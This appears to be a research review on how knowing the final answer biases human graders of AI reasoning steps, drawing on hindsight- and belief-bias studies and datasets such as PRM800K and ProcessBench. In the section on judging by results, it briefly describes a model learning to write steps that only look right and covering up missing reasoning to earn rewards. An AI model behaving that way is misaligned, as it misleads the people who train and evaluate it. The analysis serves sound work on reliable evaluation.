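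Roese and Vohs treat memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability as three levels, from lowest to highest, so that "I knew it" implies "it had to happen". They acknowledge that the evidence for this is sparse. It also fits poorly with the election studies, because foreseeability should correlate with the lower levels if it includes them. After a setback of their own, people who felt in control often say they could never have seen it coming, even if they can explain why it happened. Bystanders, such as supporters of a losing team, tend to claim that they saw it coming. Graders judge work that isn't theirs, so if they behave like bystanders, they won't share the tendency to call a setback unforeseeable.

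### Why does it happen?

Fischhoff suggested several mechanisms. One is anchoring, in which people start from a salient number and adjust it too little. Someone who knows that the Gurkhas won may start at 100% and look for reasons to lower that estimate. Another is that people reason backwards from the result, which hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. He thought the best explanation was that people immediately absorb the result into the rest of what they know about the event, so naturally that they don't notice.

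Later researchers developed the last two ideas into separate theories. In the first, people build a causal story that leads to the result, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008) proposed such a theory of felt inevitability in *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*. It helps to explain why, according to Roese and Vohs, a surprising result can increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. How easily the explanation comes also matters. People who had to list two reasons for a result showed more bias than people who had to list ten, apparently because the difficulty of finding ten made the result feel less obvious. The difference vanished when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

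The other theory is knowledge updating. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, explain it with two German colleagues who bet on the American presidential election of 2000. Peter picked Gore. Later he had forgotten his bet and recalled picking Bush. In their model, Peter's first choice depended on four clues, which he checked in order of importance:

1. Which candidate would do better for the economy? Peter did not know.
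2. Which had more charisma? He thought Gore had little, but he had no opinion about Bush.
3. Was either a sitting president running again? Neither was.
4. Which belonged to the party in power? Gore did, so Peter picked Gore.

When Peter tried to recall his choice after the election, he could not, so he worked it out again from the same clues, now knowing that Bush had won. The second clue, charisma, had been blank, but winners tend to have charisma, so his mind filled it in as a "yes" for Bush. That clue now decided the choice before he reached the fourth, and he "remembered" picking Bush. In the model, the result changes the knowledge from which he reconstructs his choice, not the memory of the choice itself.

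*Hindsight bias* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2000) tested the model in two studies. People's knowledge shifted towards the result after they learned it, and the bias shrank when the researchers helped them retrieve what they had known before. The model accounted for about three quarters of the cases in which the bias, or its reverse, occurred. On this view the bias is a by-product of learning. Using results to fill gaps in knowledge improves people's next judgment, but it also makes them lose track of what they used to think.

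The learning account, unlike simple anchoring, predicts that people can show hindsight bias after learning facts related to a question but not its answer. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, asked people to estimate the populations of countries, then showed some of them the true figures for other countries. These people's memories of their own estimates shifted even though they had not seen the correct answers, and their estimates for new countries improved. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* replicated this pattern with 300 people and the sugar content of foods. These studies are good evidence that learning can cause the bias in memory for numerical estimates, but they provide little evidence about judgments such as whether a war was inevitable. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, concluded that no single theory covers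 all forms of the bias. Roese and Vohs link knowledge updating mainly to distorted memory, causal stories mainly to the feeling that an event was inevitable, and ease of explanation and the wish to look competent mainly to the feeling that it was foreseeable.

### The curse of knowledge

In Fischhoff's third experiment, people had to guess what less informed people thought. Knowledge other than results also makes this difficult, a problem that Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named the curse of knowledge in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Economists usually assume that the better-informed party in a deal can work out what the other party would think. Camerer and colleagues found in experiments that informed people could not ignore what they knew even when it was in their interest. Trading in a market reduced the error by about half. So a grader's wish to be accurate, or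 a payment for accuracy, may well reduce the effect of knowing the answer but not remove it.

### Predictions for a grader who knows the answer

None of these experiments involved people who grade reasoning steps, so the claims below about a grader who knows the correct answer before reading the first step are predictions.

Once a grader has found the error in a solution that ended badly, it will seem like one that anyone would have caught. The grader can still label the step correctly, because it really is invalid, but will overestimate how many people would have caught the error without the answer, as Fischhoff's students did when they guessed what others had thought. The search for the error carries a greater risk. Roese and Vohs report that people often settle on the first plausible cause of a bad result, so a grader who knows that something went wrong may blame an early step that is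 valid but unusual. Under the labeling rule of Uesato and colleagues, every later step then counts as incorrect too.

If a bad result feels inevitable in hindsight, a sound but unlucky approach will look careless. Suppose a solver rewrites 16/64 + 1/2 as 32/128 + 64/128, gets 96/128, and then wrongly reduces this to 2/3. Only the last step is invalid. A grader who knows that the answer is 3/4 may feel that such large denominators were bound to cause trouble and may mark the first step down for it, which would be a false negative. This could happen under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, which have graders judge whether a step is reasonable in context as well as correct.

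The curse of knowledge implies that a gap in an argument will look easy to fill to someone who knows the answer. Suppose a problem asks how many regions the lines joining five points on a circle divide it into, if no three lines cross at the same point inside it. A solver counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one to four points, writes that the number doubles each time, and answers 16. The answer is right, but the rule is false, because six points give 31. A grader who knows that 16 is right may find the missing argument easy to imagine and pass the step, which would be a false positive. Blank, Musch and Pohl cite a similar effect in a study by Hom and Ciaramitaro, where people who knew the solution to an anagram or an insight problem misjudged when it had become obvious.

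Distorted memory should matter only to a grader who judged the steps before learning the answer. If later asked to defend or revise those marks, the grader would remember them as more consistent with the result than they were. Writing down the first marks would remove the problem.

How strong these effects would be depends on which explanation is right. If graders anchor on the answer, it should affect their view of every step. If they build causal stories, it should matter most in solutions that read smoothly. If they update their knowledge, the answer should fill in only what they did not already know, so it should not change how they judge a multiplication they can check. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people judging which of two German cities was larger. Simulated people who knew 30% of the relevant facts had a bias score of 34%, and those who knew 90% had a score of 5%. The simulation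 assumed that a result changes only missing facts, so this gap was partly built in. But it suggests looking for bias in the labels of steps that a grader cannot fully check.

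## What happens when human graders of reasoning can see the final answer?

A grader who knows that a solution ends in the right answer is in much the same position as someone judging an argument whose conclusion they already believe. Psychologists have studied such judgments since at least the 1920s. They use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to accept an argument as valid because one believes its conclusion.

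### Arguments with believable conclusions

Most of the experiments use syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion about categories of things from two premises. For example, from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, someone might conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow a world in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. It does follow if the premises are instead that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, since the inexpensive addictive things can't be cigarettes.

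In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard placed problems like these in passages of about 80 words on topics such as smoking and police dogs. They told students to treat every statement in the passage as true and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the arguments were valid, and half the conclusions were believable. The table gives the percentage of answers in which students accepted the conclusion.

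| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In Experiment 1, the students accepted a believable conclusion 92% of the time whether it followed or not. When logic and belief conflicted, they answered correctly only 27% of the time, and no more than 48% of the time in the later experiments. Logic still influenced their answers, since they accepted far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable.

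The later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. In Experiment 2, one group read the two premises without the surrounding passage and another did not have to explain its answers, but both showed the same bias. In Experiment 3, the instructions twice told students to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

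The study's most useful result for graders is that students who started from an argument's premises were less swayed by whether its conclusion was believable. In Experiment 3 and one group of Experiment 2, students thought aloud as they worked. Those who mentioned only the conclusion accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, those who mentioned the conclusion and then a premise accepted 78%, and those who started from the premises accepted 54%. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, the three groups wrongly rejected 70%, 48% and 30%. So a grader who reads the working before looking at the answer might be less biased. But the students chose their own order, and those who started from the premises may have been more careful in other ways. Even they accepted more than half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

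The bias was stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones, and Evans and colleagues considered three reasons. People may accept a conclusion they like without checking it, although the thinking-aloud records gave this little support. They may also think they can say "yes" to an invalid conclusion because the premises don't contradict it. Or the unbelievable conclusions may not have been unbelievable enough. On a seven-point scale of believability, other students had rated the believable conclusions near the top and the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. The experiments could not distinguish between the last two reasons. If the last one is right, a reference answer could bias graders against valid steps more strongly than the unbelievable conclusions biased people against valid syllogisms, because it shows plainly that a final answer is wrong.

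### Worse reasoning or a lower bar?

The pattern in the table seems to show that people reason worse when they believe the conclusion. According to *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this reading in 2010. They argued that belief makes people readier to say "valid" but doesn't change their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments.

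A simple model from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell a signal from noise, shows how this could be. Suppose each argument strikes the reader as having some strength. The strengths of invalid arguments follow a bell curve around 0 and those of valid arguments a bell curve around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reader accepts any argument whose strength exceeds a bar $c$. The chance of accepting an argument is then

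$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi(\mu - c),$$

where $\mu$ is 1 for valid and 0 for invalid arguments, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the reader sets the bar at 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions and at −0.5 for believable ones.

| Conclusion | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable (bar at 0.5) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
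| Believable (bar at −0.5) | 93% | 69% | 24 points |

The gap between valid and invalid arguments shrinks from 38 percentage points to 24, even though the two bell curves haven't moved and the reader can tell the arguments apart exactly as well as before. Differences between percentages are therefore a poor measure of reasoning ability.

Under the model, the 1983 data still suggest that students were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they disbelieved the conclusion. Converting the percentages from Experiment 3 into distances between the two curves gives 1.6 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.9 for believable ones. These estimates are fragile because they combine all the students and one of the four percentages rests on only four acceptances. Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, using a method that allows for differences between people and between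 problems. They found that believability does not generally change how well people tell valid from invalid syllogisms, which partly supports Dube and his colleagues. They also found signs that the effect of believability depends on the person's reasoning ability.

The effect of believability on accuracy may also depend on the task. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Their team also found the effect among people of higher cognitive ability and when there was no time limit, according to a summary in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people saw two syllogisms side by side and picked the valid one. The bias disappeared in this task, where a general readiness to say "valid" can't help. When people could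 view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones.

Even when belief doesn't affect accuracy, it is hard to tell what it does affect. Only the difference $\mu - c$ matters in the formula, so lowering the criterion $c$ by 1 has the same effect as making every argument seem stronger by 1. Trippas and colleagues therefore decline to call the effect a mere response bias.

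If seeing a right final answer only makes a grader more lenient, the grader still ranks the steps within a solution correctly, and a stricter cutoff on confidence ratings for solutions with right answers could correct the step labels. If it makes the grader worse at telling good steps from bad ones, no cutoff can recover the lost information. The second case is a real possibility for olympiad solutions, because their steps are more like complex syllogisms than simple ones.

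### What graders of solutions see

Three research teams have described in some detail how people graded reasoning steps for them, and all three let the graders see the correct final answer.

The graders who labelled Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset saw the answer in brackets after the problem, before the first step of the solution. The team provided the answers because this "can sometimes help labelers resolve their own misunderstandings". It did not provide worked solutions, because these might have biased graders towards one route.

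Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, each with a worked solution and the model's solution.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if there was one. The experts had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had passed an examination, but they hesitated when they weren't sure of the correct approach, which made their work slower and less reliable. The team then gave them the worked solutions and answers, but told them to check every step themselves. The paper gives no figures for how the labels changed.

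| Dataset | Correct answer shown | Worked solution shown | Solutions graded | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school training labels (2022) | yes | yes | 1,560, on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong | find the first major mistake |
| PRM800K (2023) | yes | no | about 75,000, of which about 14% ended correctly | label each step, usually up to the first negative one |
| ProcessBench (2024) | yes | yes | 3,400, half with right answers | find the earliest error |

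Every group of graders in these projects had the final answer, so their labels can't be compared directly with labels from graders who didn't. Researchers can still check whether the labels fit the patterns that bias would produce.

The written instructions for PRM800K let graders give the top mark to a step that turns out to lead in the wrong direction, if a smart person might have tried it and the dead end wasn't immediately obvious. This comes close to telling graders to avoid outcome bias, although hindsight may make a dead end look more obvious than it was. Under the instructions, graders should also reject any step that takes pencil and paper to verify, because the solver hasn't explained it well enough. This reduces the number of steps that graders pass without really checking, although the curse of knowledge may make a step look easier to verify than it is.

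One example in the instructions addresses belief bias almost directly. A solver wants to show that the solutions of $x^2 + x = 0$ are integers. He rewrites the equation as $x(x+1) = 0$, assumes $x$ is not 0, divides by $x$ to get $x = -1$, and concludes that the proof is complete because $-1$ is an integer. The statement is true, but he never considered $x = 0$, so under the instructions the grader should mark the last step as bad.

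### When the final answer is wrong

If the problem is sound and the reference answer is correct, a wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an invalid step, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false result. It doesn't show which step is invalid, so the grader may blame the wrong one.

PRM800K consists mostly of such solutions. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, graders built solutions one step at a time. The model proposed several versions of the next step, graders labeled them, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If all were bad, graders could write their own. About 85% of these solutions reached the correct answer. This method was slow, and graders spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions.

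In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions, and Lightman and colleagues picked for grading the ones that ended in a wrong answer but that their current best reward model scored highly. The reward model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. Only 13.2% of the solutions graded in this phase reached the correct answer, and most of those got in because the researchers added them deliberately or because the automatic check of the final answer made a mistake.

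Lightman and colleagues do not say whether graders could read the steps after the one they were judging. This may not matter much, because anyone who had graded a few dozen of these solutions would have noticed that most contained errors, and could expect one in the next solution before reading it.

Suppose a problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. (The answer is 14.) Most solvers would call the numerator $x$. One solver instead calls the denominator $d$, so the numerator is $(d+7)/3$, which is valid but unusual. He then sets this equal to $2d/5$ and multiplies out to get $5d + 7 = 6d$ instead of $5d + 35 = 6d$. A grader who expects an error may reject the unusual opening as unreasonable. In the second phase, the task ended at the first negative label, so that grader would never have reached the real mistake.

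The researchers did check for such errors. Before the second phase, each grader labeled 30 solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect. Only graders who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 similar problems into each later round and removed graders whose work got worse. These checks should have caught graders who often blamed the wrong step, but they would not have caught a mistake that the researchers shared, for example because they too knew the answer when they chose the step to blame.

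Knowing the answer can also help a grader. If a solution to the fraction problem above ends with "7" and the screen shows that the correct answer is 14, a grader who has approved every step knows that he has missed something. In ProcessBench, experts almost always found an error when a solution's answer was wrong. They found none in fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and Zheng and colleagues discarded these. But the experts knew there was an error to find, so the low figure is evidence that they blamed some step, not that they blamed the right one.

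Agreement between graders is a better test of whether they blame the right step. On the grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high, because the researchers had used the same solutions to identify and remove the 4 of their 21 annotators who agreed least with the others. Graders agreed much less on harder problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions that the experts judged to contain an error, the first three experts chose the same step in 67% of cases for grade-school problems, but in only 48% for Omni-MATH, the set with the highest rate of errors. When the three experts didn't agree, the team asked a fourth and a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three verdicts matched. This removed about 30% of all solutions.

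Graders may disagree about where an error is even if knowing the answer misled none of them, because a long solution may contain several doubtful steps and experts may reasonably differ over which is the first real error. But solutions to hard problems often have no obviously wrong step, and that is where graders looking for one can most easily blame the wrong step.

### When the final answer is right

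Belief bias predicts that graders will accept invalid steps in solutions with correct answers. These grading mistakes are much harder to detect because a correct final answer gives no sign that the grader missed an error.

For each of their models, Uesato and colleagues had two annotators check 200 solutions with correct final answers. One problem was about a boat that took in 2 liters of water for every 10 feet its owner rowed. The model wrote 0.2 liters instead of 2, calculated a total of 1.6 liters for 80 feet, then gave the correct final answer, 16. The annotator marked the 0.2-liter line as the first mistake. In another solution, an annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as a mistake, although the researchers considered the solution correct. Both examples come from five that the researchers picked at random for one model.

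The annotators agreed on whether a solution was free of errors 87% of the time. That sounds high, but most solutions were free of errors, so two people who barely looked would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator passes 89% of solutions at random, they will agree about 80% of the time ($0.89^2 + 0.11^2$). Agreement of 87% is then only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which matches the kappa of 0.34 that the researchers reported. For finding the first wrong step in the training solutions, the kappa was 0.915.

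The disagreement between annotators had a large effect on the results. For one model, an average of 19.8% of solutions with the right answer had a faulty step. The share was 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. So in three quarters of the solutions where at least one annotator found a mistake, the other did not.

Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes themselves, which are usually clear when the answer is wrong and tend to be subtle when it is right. Belief bias could also explain it, since a right answer may reassure some annotators more than others and so lead them to disagree more about these solutions. Both explanations predict the same figures, and only annotators who had not seen the answer could have provided the evidence to distinguish them. The kappas also come from different tasks, because one set of annotators had to locate a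 mistake and the other only had to say whether there was one.

ProcessBench is the best evidence of how common these flaws are. It contains solutions by twelve open models to problems from four collections of increasing difficulty.

| Problems | Right-answer solutions | With an error, according to the experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
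| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rise with difficulty held for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest. Although the experts could see the right answer and a worked solution, they found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer.

These figures even allow a rough limit on how often it misled them. Let $f$ be the true share of right-answer solutions that contain an error, and let $m$ be the share of those flawed solutions that the experts passed. If they never saw an error where there was none, then

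$$f(1 - m) = 0.518.$$

Since $f$ can't be more than 1, $m$ can't be more than 0.482. So the experts passed at most about 48% of the flawed solutions in this set, whereas the students in the syllogism experiments accepted between 66% and 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because a long solution may contain several errors and they had to notice only one. For the grade-school set, the same calculation gives a limit of 96.5%, which is too high to be informative, although the errors there are much easier to see.

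The assumption that the experts never marked an error where there was none is also doubtful. Zheng and colleagues counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, and how much justification an olympiad solution needs is a matter of judgment. An expert who has a worked solution may tend to think that a solution taking a different route has left something out. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions to avoid this bias. False alarms would make the true share of flawed solutions lower than the table suggests, while belief bias would make it higher. Requiring three experts to agree should have removed many individual mistakes of both kinds, but not a bias that most of the experts shared.

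### Do the labels contain more than the answer?

If graders had based their labels only on the final answer, the labels would be no more useful for training than the answer itself. Uesato and colleagues compared the two. They trained a model on human-written solutions, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and used three different methods to pick one. They then measured how many of the chosen solutions with right answers contained a faulty step.

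| How the solution was chosen | Faulty steps among right answers | Range, depending on whether both annotators had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The most common final answer | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Reward model trained on step labels | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

Both reward models removed most of the faulty solutions, and the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. When the researchers then used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the one trained on final answers did slightly better, with 3.4% against 3.8%. The study's best result, 3.4%, therefore did not depend on step labels from human graders.

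The labels may still have been useful. The step-label model had only 1,560 solutions to learn from and started from a copy of the final-answer model, so the two were likely to behave alike. The problems were also easy ones where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. On problems where it often does, labels based on final answers would reward many more flawed solutions.

Another result from the same study is better evidence that the annotators judged the steps themselves. The reward model trained only on final answers learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. If the annotators had labeled every step by whether the final answer was right, these two figures would be the same.

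Much of the gap probably comes from correct early steps in solutions that later go wrong. But Uesato and colleagues also looked at the last step alone, where the two kinds of label can differ only if the answer is right and an annotator has found a mistake on the way to it. Even there, the model agreed more with the annotators than with the labels based on the final answer. It was not trained on any step labels, so it must have responded to something in the text of these solutions that the annotators had also noticed.

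Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. They had reward models choose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science. The model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two models had learned from different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, using their large step-label model in place of human graders. Step labels were again better.

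These tests reward a model for choosing right answers. They show that the graders often located real errors in solutions with wrong answers, which make up most of PRM800K, but they reveal much less about whether the graders caught invalid steps in solutions with right answers. The experiment with smaller models suggests that they sometimes did. In that experiment, the large model also gave a single verdict on each whole solution, and training on these verdicts worked better than training on a check of the final answer. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the final-answer check passes and the large model can reject. The large model could have learned to reject them from human graders who rejected such steps, or it could have learned what bad steps look like from solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues did not count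 how many right-answer solutions it rejected.

Any leniency in human labels also affects the tests that researchers use to compare step graders. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still used ProcessBench for this purpose in September 2026. A model scores well on ProcessBench by placing the error at the same step as the experts, or by agreeing with them that there is no error. If the experts passed an invalid step because the final answer was right, a model that correctly flags the step is marked wrong.

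## When is it reasonable to let the result count?

A right final answer makes it more likely that the working was sound. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (2026) compared two models' right and wrong solutions to geometry problems, and the right ones scored higher on all four measures of the intermediate work. It may therefore be reasonable for a grader to take the answer into account, depending mainly on how much of the working the grader can check and how often flawed working still leads to a right answer.

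### The case for judging by results

Baron and Hershey themselves called it a generally good rule that bad outcomes are a sign of bad decisions. Someone who knows only that a decision ended badly can reasonably start by assuming it was a poor one, which is why governments set up commissions of inquiry after a space-shuttle accident but not usually after a policy that turns out well. Baron and Hershey thought overapplying the rule was usually fairly harmless, but less so when a malpractice award or an election depends on it.

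They thought results were most useful when the decision maker knows a lot that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge. An investment adviser can invent a good explanation afterwards more easily than he can invent good returns. If his clients judge him by the returns, he gains nothing from a misleading explanation. Judging by results therefore discourages concealment, as long as the results are hard to fake.

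The same argument supports checking a model's final answers. A model that earns rewards for steps that look right may learn to write steps that only look right, and matching the reference answer is harder to fake. But a model can sometimes get the answer without deriving it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small model answer competition problems without writing any reasoning. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the collection. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right answer without a derivation. They suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers from its training data. Rewarding the final answer in such cases encourages the model to cover up missing reasoning.

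Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked again when judging by outcomes is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized earlier research for failing to show that such judgments are biased. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". He presumably had in mind an argument such as "good decisions usually turn out well, so a decision that turned out well was probably good". That is a fallacy, since bad decisions might turn out well just as often. But if good decisions turn out well more often than bad ones, a good result does make it more likely that the decision was good, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

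### How much is a right answer worth?

Suppose a grader has read a solution and is 70% sure that it contains no error. She then learns that the final answer is right. If a share $a$ of sound solutions and a share $b$ of flawed solutions reach the right answer, her confidence should become

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{0.7a}{0.7a + 0.3b}.$$

Valid steps from true premises lead to a true answer, so $a$ should be close to 1. Setting it at 95% allows for mistakes in the reference answer or the comparison. If flawed solutions reach the right answer 20% of the time, her confidence should rise to 0.665/0.725, or about 92%. If they reach it 60% of the time, it should rise only to 0.665/0.845, or about 79%.

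If $a$ and $b$ are equal, her confidence should stay at 70%. In the surgery experiments, the 8% risk of death was the same whether or not the decision to operate was wise, so the patient's survival was not evidence for or against the decision.

Researchers seldom report $b$. They usually report the share $f$ of right-answer solutions that contain a flaw. If a share $r$ of all solutions reach the right answer, and every solution with a wrong answer contains an error, then

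$$b = \frac{fr}{fr + (1 - r)}.$$

The numerator is the share of solutions with flawed reasoning but a right answer, and the denominator is the share with flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues measured $f$ for ProcessBench, but they deliberately sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their data don't give a natural value for $r$. The table therefore shows $b$ for a solver that gets half the problems right and for one that gets 80% right. The figures in brackets show how sure a grader who started out 70% sure should be after seeing a right answer.

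| Problems | Flawed share of right answers ($f$) | $b$ if half of solutions are right | $b$ if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 3.5% | 3% (98%) | 12% (95%) |
| Competitions (MATH) | 18.8% | 16% (93%) | 43% (84%) |
| Olympiads (OlympiadBench) | 32.2% | 24% (90%) | 56% (80%) |
| Olympiads (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% | 34% (87%) | 67% (77%) |

A right answer is strong evidence of sound working on grade-school problems, but weak evidence on olympiad problems if the solver usually gets the answer right. The last column is based on the assumption that flawed solutions are as common among strong solvers' right answers as among weak solvers', which may be too pessimistic.

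Two sets of solutions with natural proportions of right and wrong answers give very different values of $b$. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had experts check solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions were sound. Since 59 flawed solutions had right answers and 29 had wrong ones, $b$ is 59/88, or 67%. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad came with sound reasoning. (The introduction says that 57.7% of the solutions from one source, OpenMathReasoning, were flawed, but by the paper's own counts 57.7% of the right-answer solutions from that source were sound.)

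Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 130 were sound and right, 24 were flawed but right, and 83 were wrong. Here $b$ is 24/107, or 22%, even though the questions are very hard.

Much of the gap between 67% and 22% probably comes from what the researchers counted as a flaw. Guo and colleagues counted guesses and logical gaps. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even one the solver later corrected, but not a plausible claim that merely lacked justification. They also left out multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. Only 2 of their 24 flaws were in the argument that supported the answer. The others were in side remarks, attempts the solver abandoned or repaired, or calculations that didn't affect the answer. If only the 2 serious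 flaws count, $b$ falls to 2/85, or about 2%. A right answer was therefore very good evidence that the main argument was sound, but much weaker evidence that every step was valid, and step labels are supposed to record whether each step is valid.

A right answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it was picked from hundreds of attempts than when it came on the first, because a solver with many attempts will sometimes be right by luck. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of one model's right answers to competition problems had flawed reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. For problems where the most common answer was wrong but one of 256 attempts was right, it estimated that 30% of those single right answers had flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang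 and colleagues, 2025) found that taking more samples did not reduce the problem of right answers with flawed reasoning.

These averages probably still overstate how much evidence a right answer gives a careful grader. For her, $b$ should be the rate of right answers among flawed solutions that still look 70% likely to be sound after she has read them. She has already caught the obvious errors, so any she missed are likely to be subtle, and subtle errors may well leave the answer correct more often.

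### What a wrong answer shows

An answer that doesn't match the reference proves that the solution contains an error only if the reference is correct, and sometimes it isn't. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, judged 16 of the reference answers to be wrong or physically defective, and corrected the answers to the questions they kept. In the example with $b$ at 20%, a mismatch should reduce the grader's confidence from 70% to about 13%. If 16% of sound solutions failed to match because the reference was defective, the grader's confidence should fall only to about 32%.

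Even a reliable reference answer doesn't show where the error is. Suppose a solution has ten steps, exactly one of which is invalid, and the grader has no other information. Each step then has a 10% chance of being the invalid one. To do better than guess, she has to read the steps. If one step seems three times as doubtful as each of the others, its chance of being the invalid one is 3/12, or 25%. The wrong answer gives her reason to suspect every step more, but no reason to change which step she suspects most.

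She can improve on equal odds a little if she knows where errors usually occur. In ProcessBench, many first errors were in the first four steps of grade-school and competition solutions, and between the second and sixth steps of olympiad solutions. The wrong answer can also be a clue. If it is exactly twice the reference answer, she has good reason to look for a lost factor of 2.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps models detect and locate errors. They had eight language models look for the first error in each solution, with and without a reference answer that they described as known to be correct. With the answer, the models found no error in 17% of the flawed solutions, down from 38%. But they identified the first wrong step in only 38% of the flawed solutions, up from 26%, and they picked a later step in 35%, up from 21%.

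### Why a better check makes the result less useful

The more certain a grader is from her own reading, the less a right answer should change her mind.

| Confidence that the solution is sound, from reading it | After a right answer, if $b$ = 20% | After a right answer, if $b$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 61% |
| 70% | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 0% (she has found an error) | 0% | 0% |

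The last row applies to the solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64, if the grader knows how fractions work. Mang and colleagues use the same cancellation as their example of a "numerical coincidence", a category that made up 22 of the 131 flaws they classified in solutions with right answers.

There is some evidence that people rely less on results when they can see more of the process. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people appraised someone else's predictions of which companies would go bankrupt. Knowing the outcome affected their appraisals less when they could observe how the person had made the predictions.

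The check has to cover whatever might be wrong with the step. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, checked the arithmetic automatically and found slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the right answers from the five strongest models it tested. But a solution that misstates the rule it uses and still gets the right number passes all the automatic checks in *EngTrace*, so a person has to read it. After an arithmetic check, a right answer can still reduce doubt about the rule, but not for a reader who has already examined the rule.

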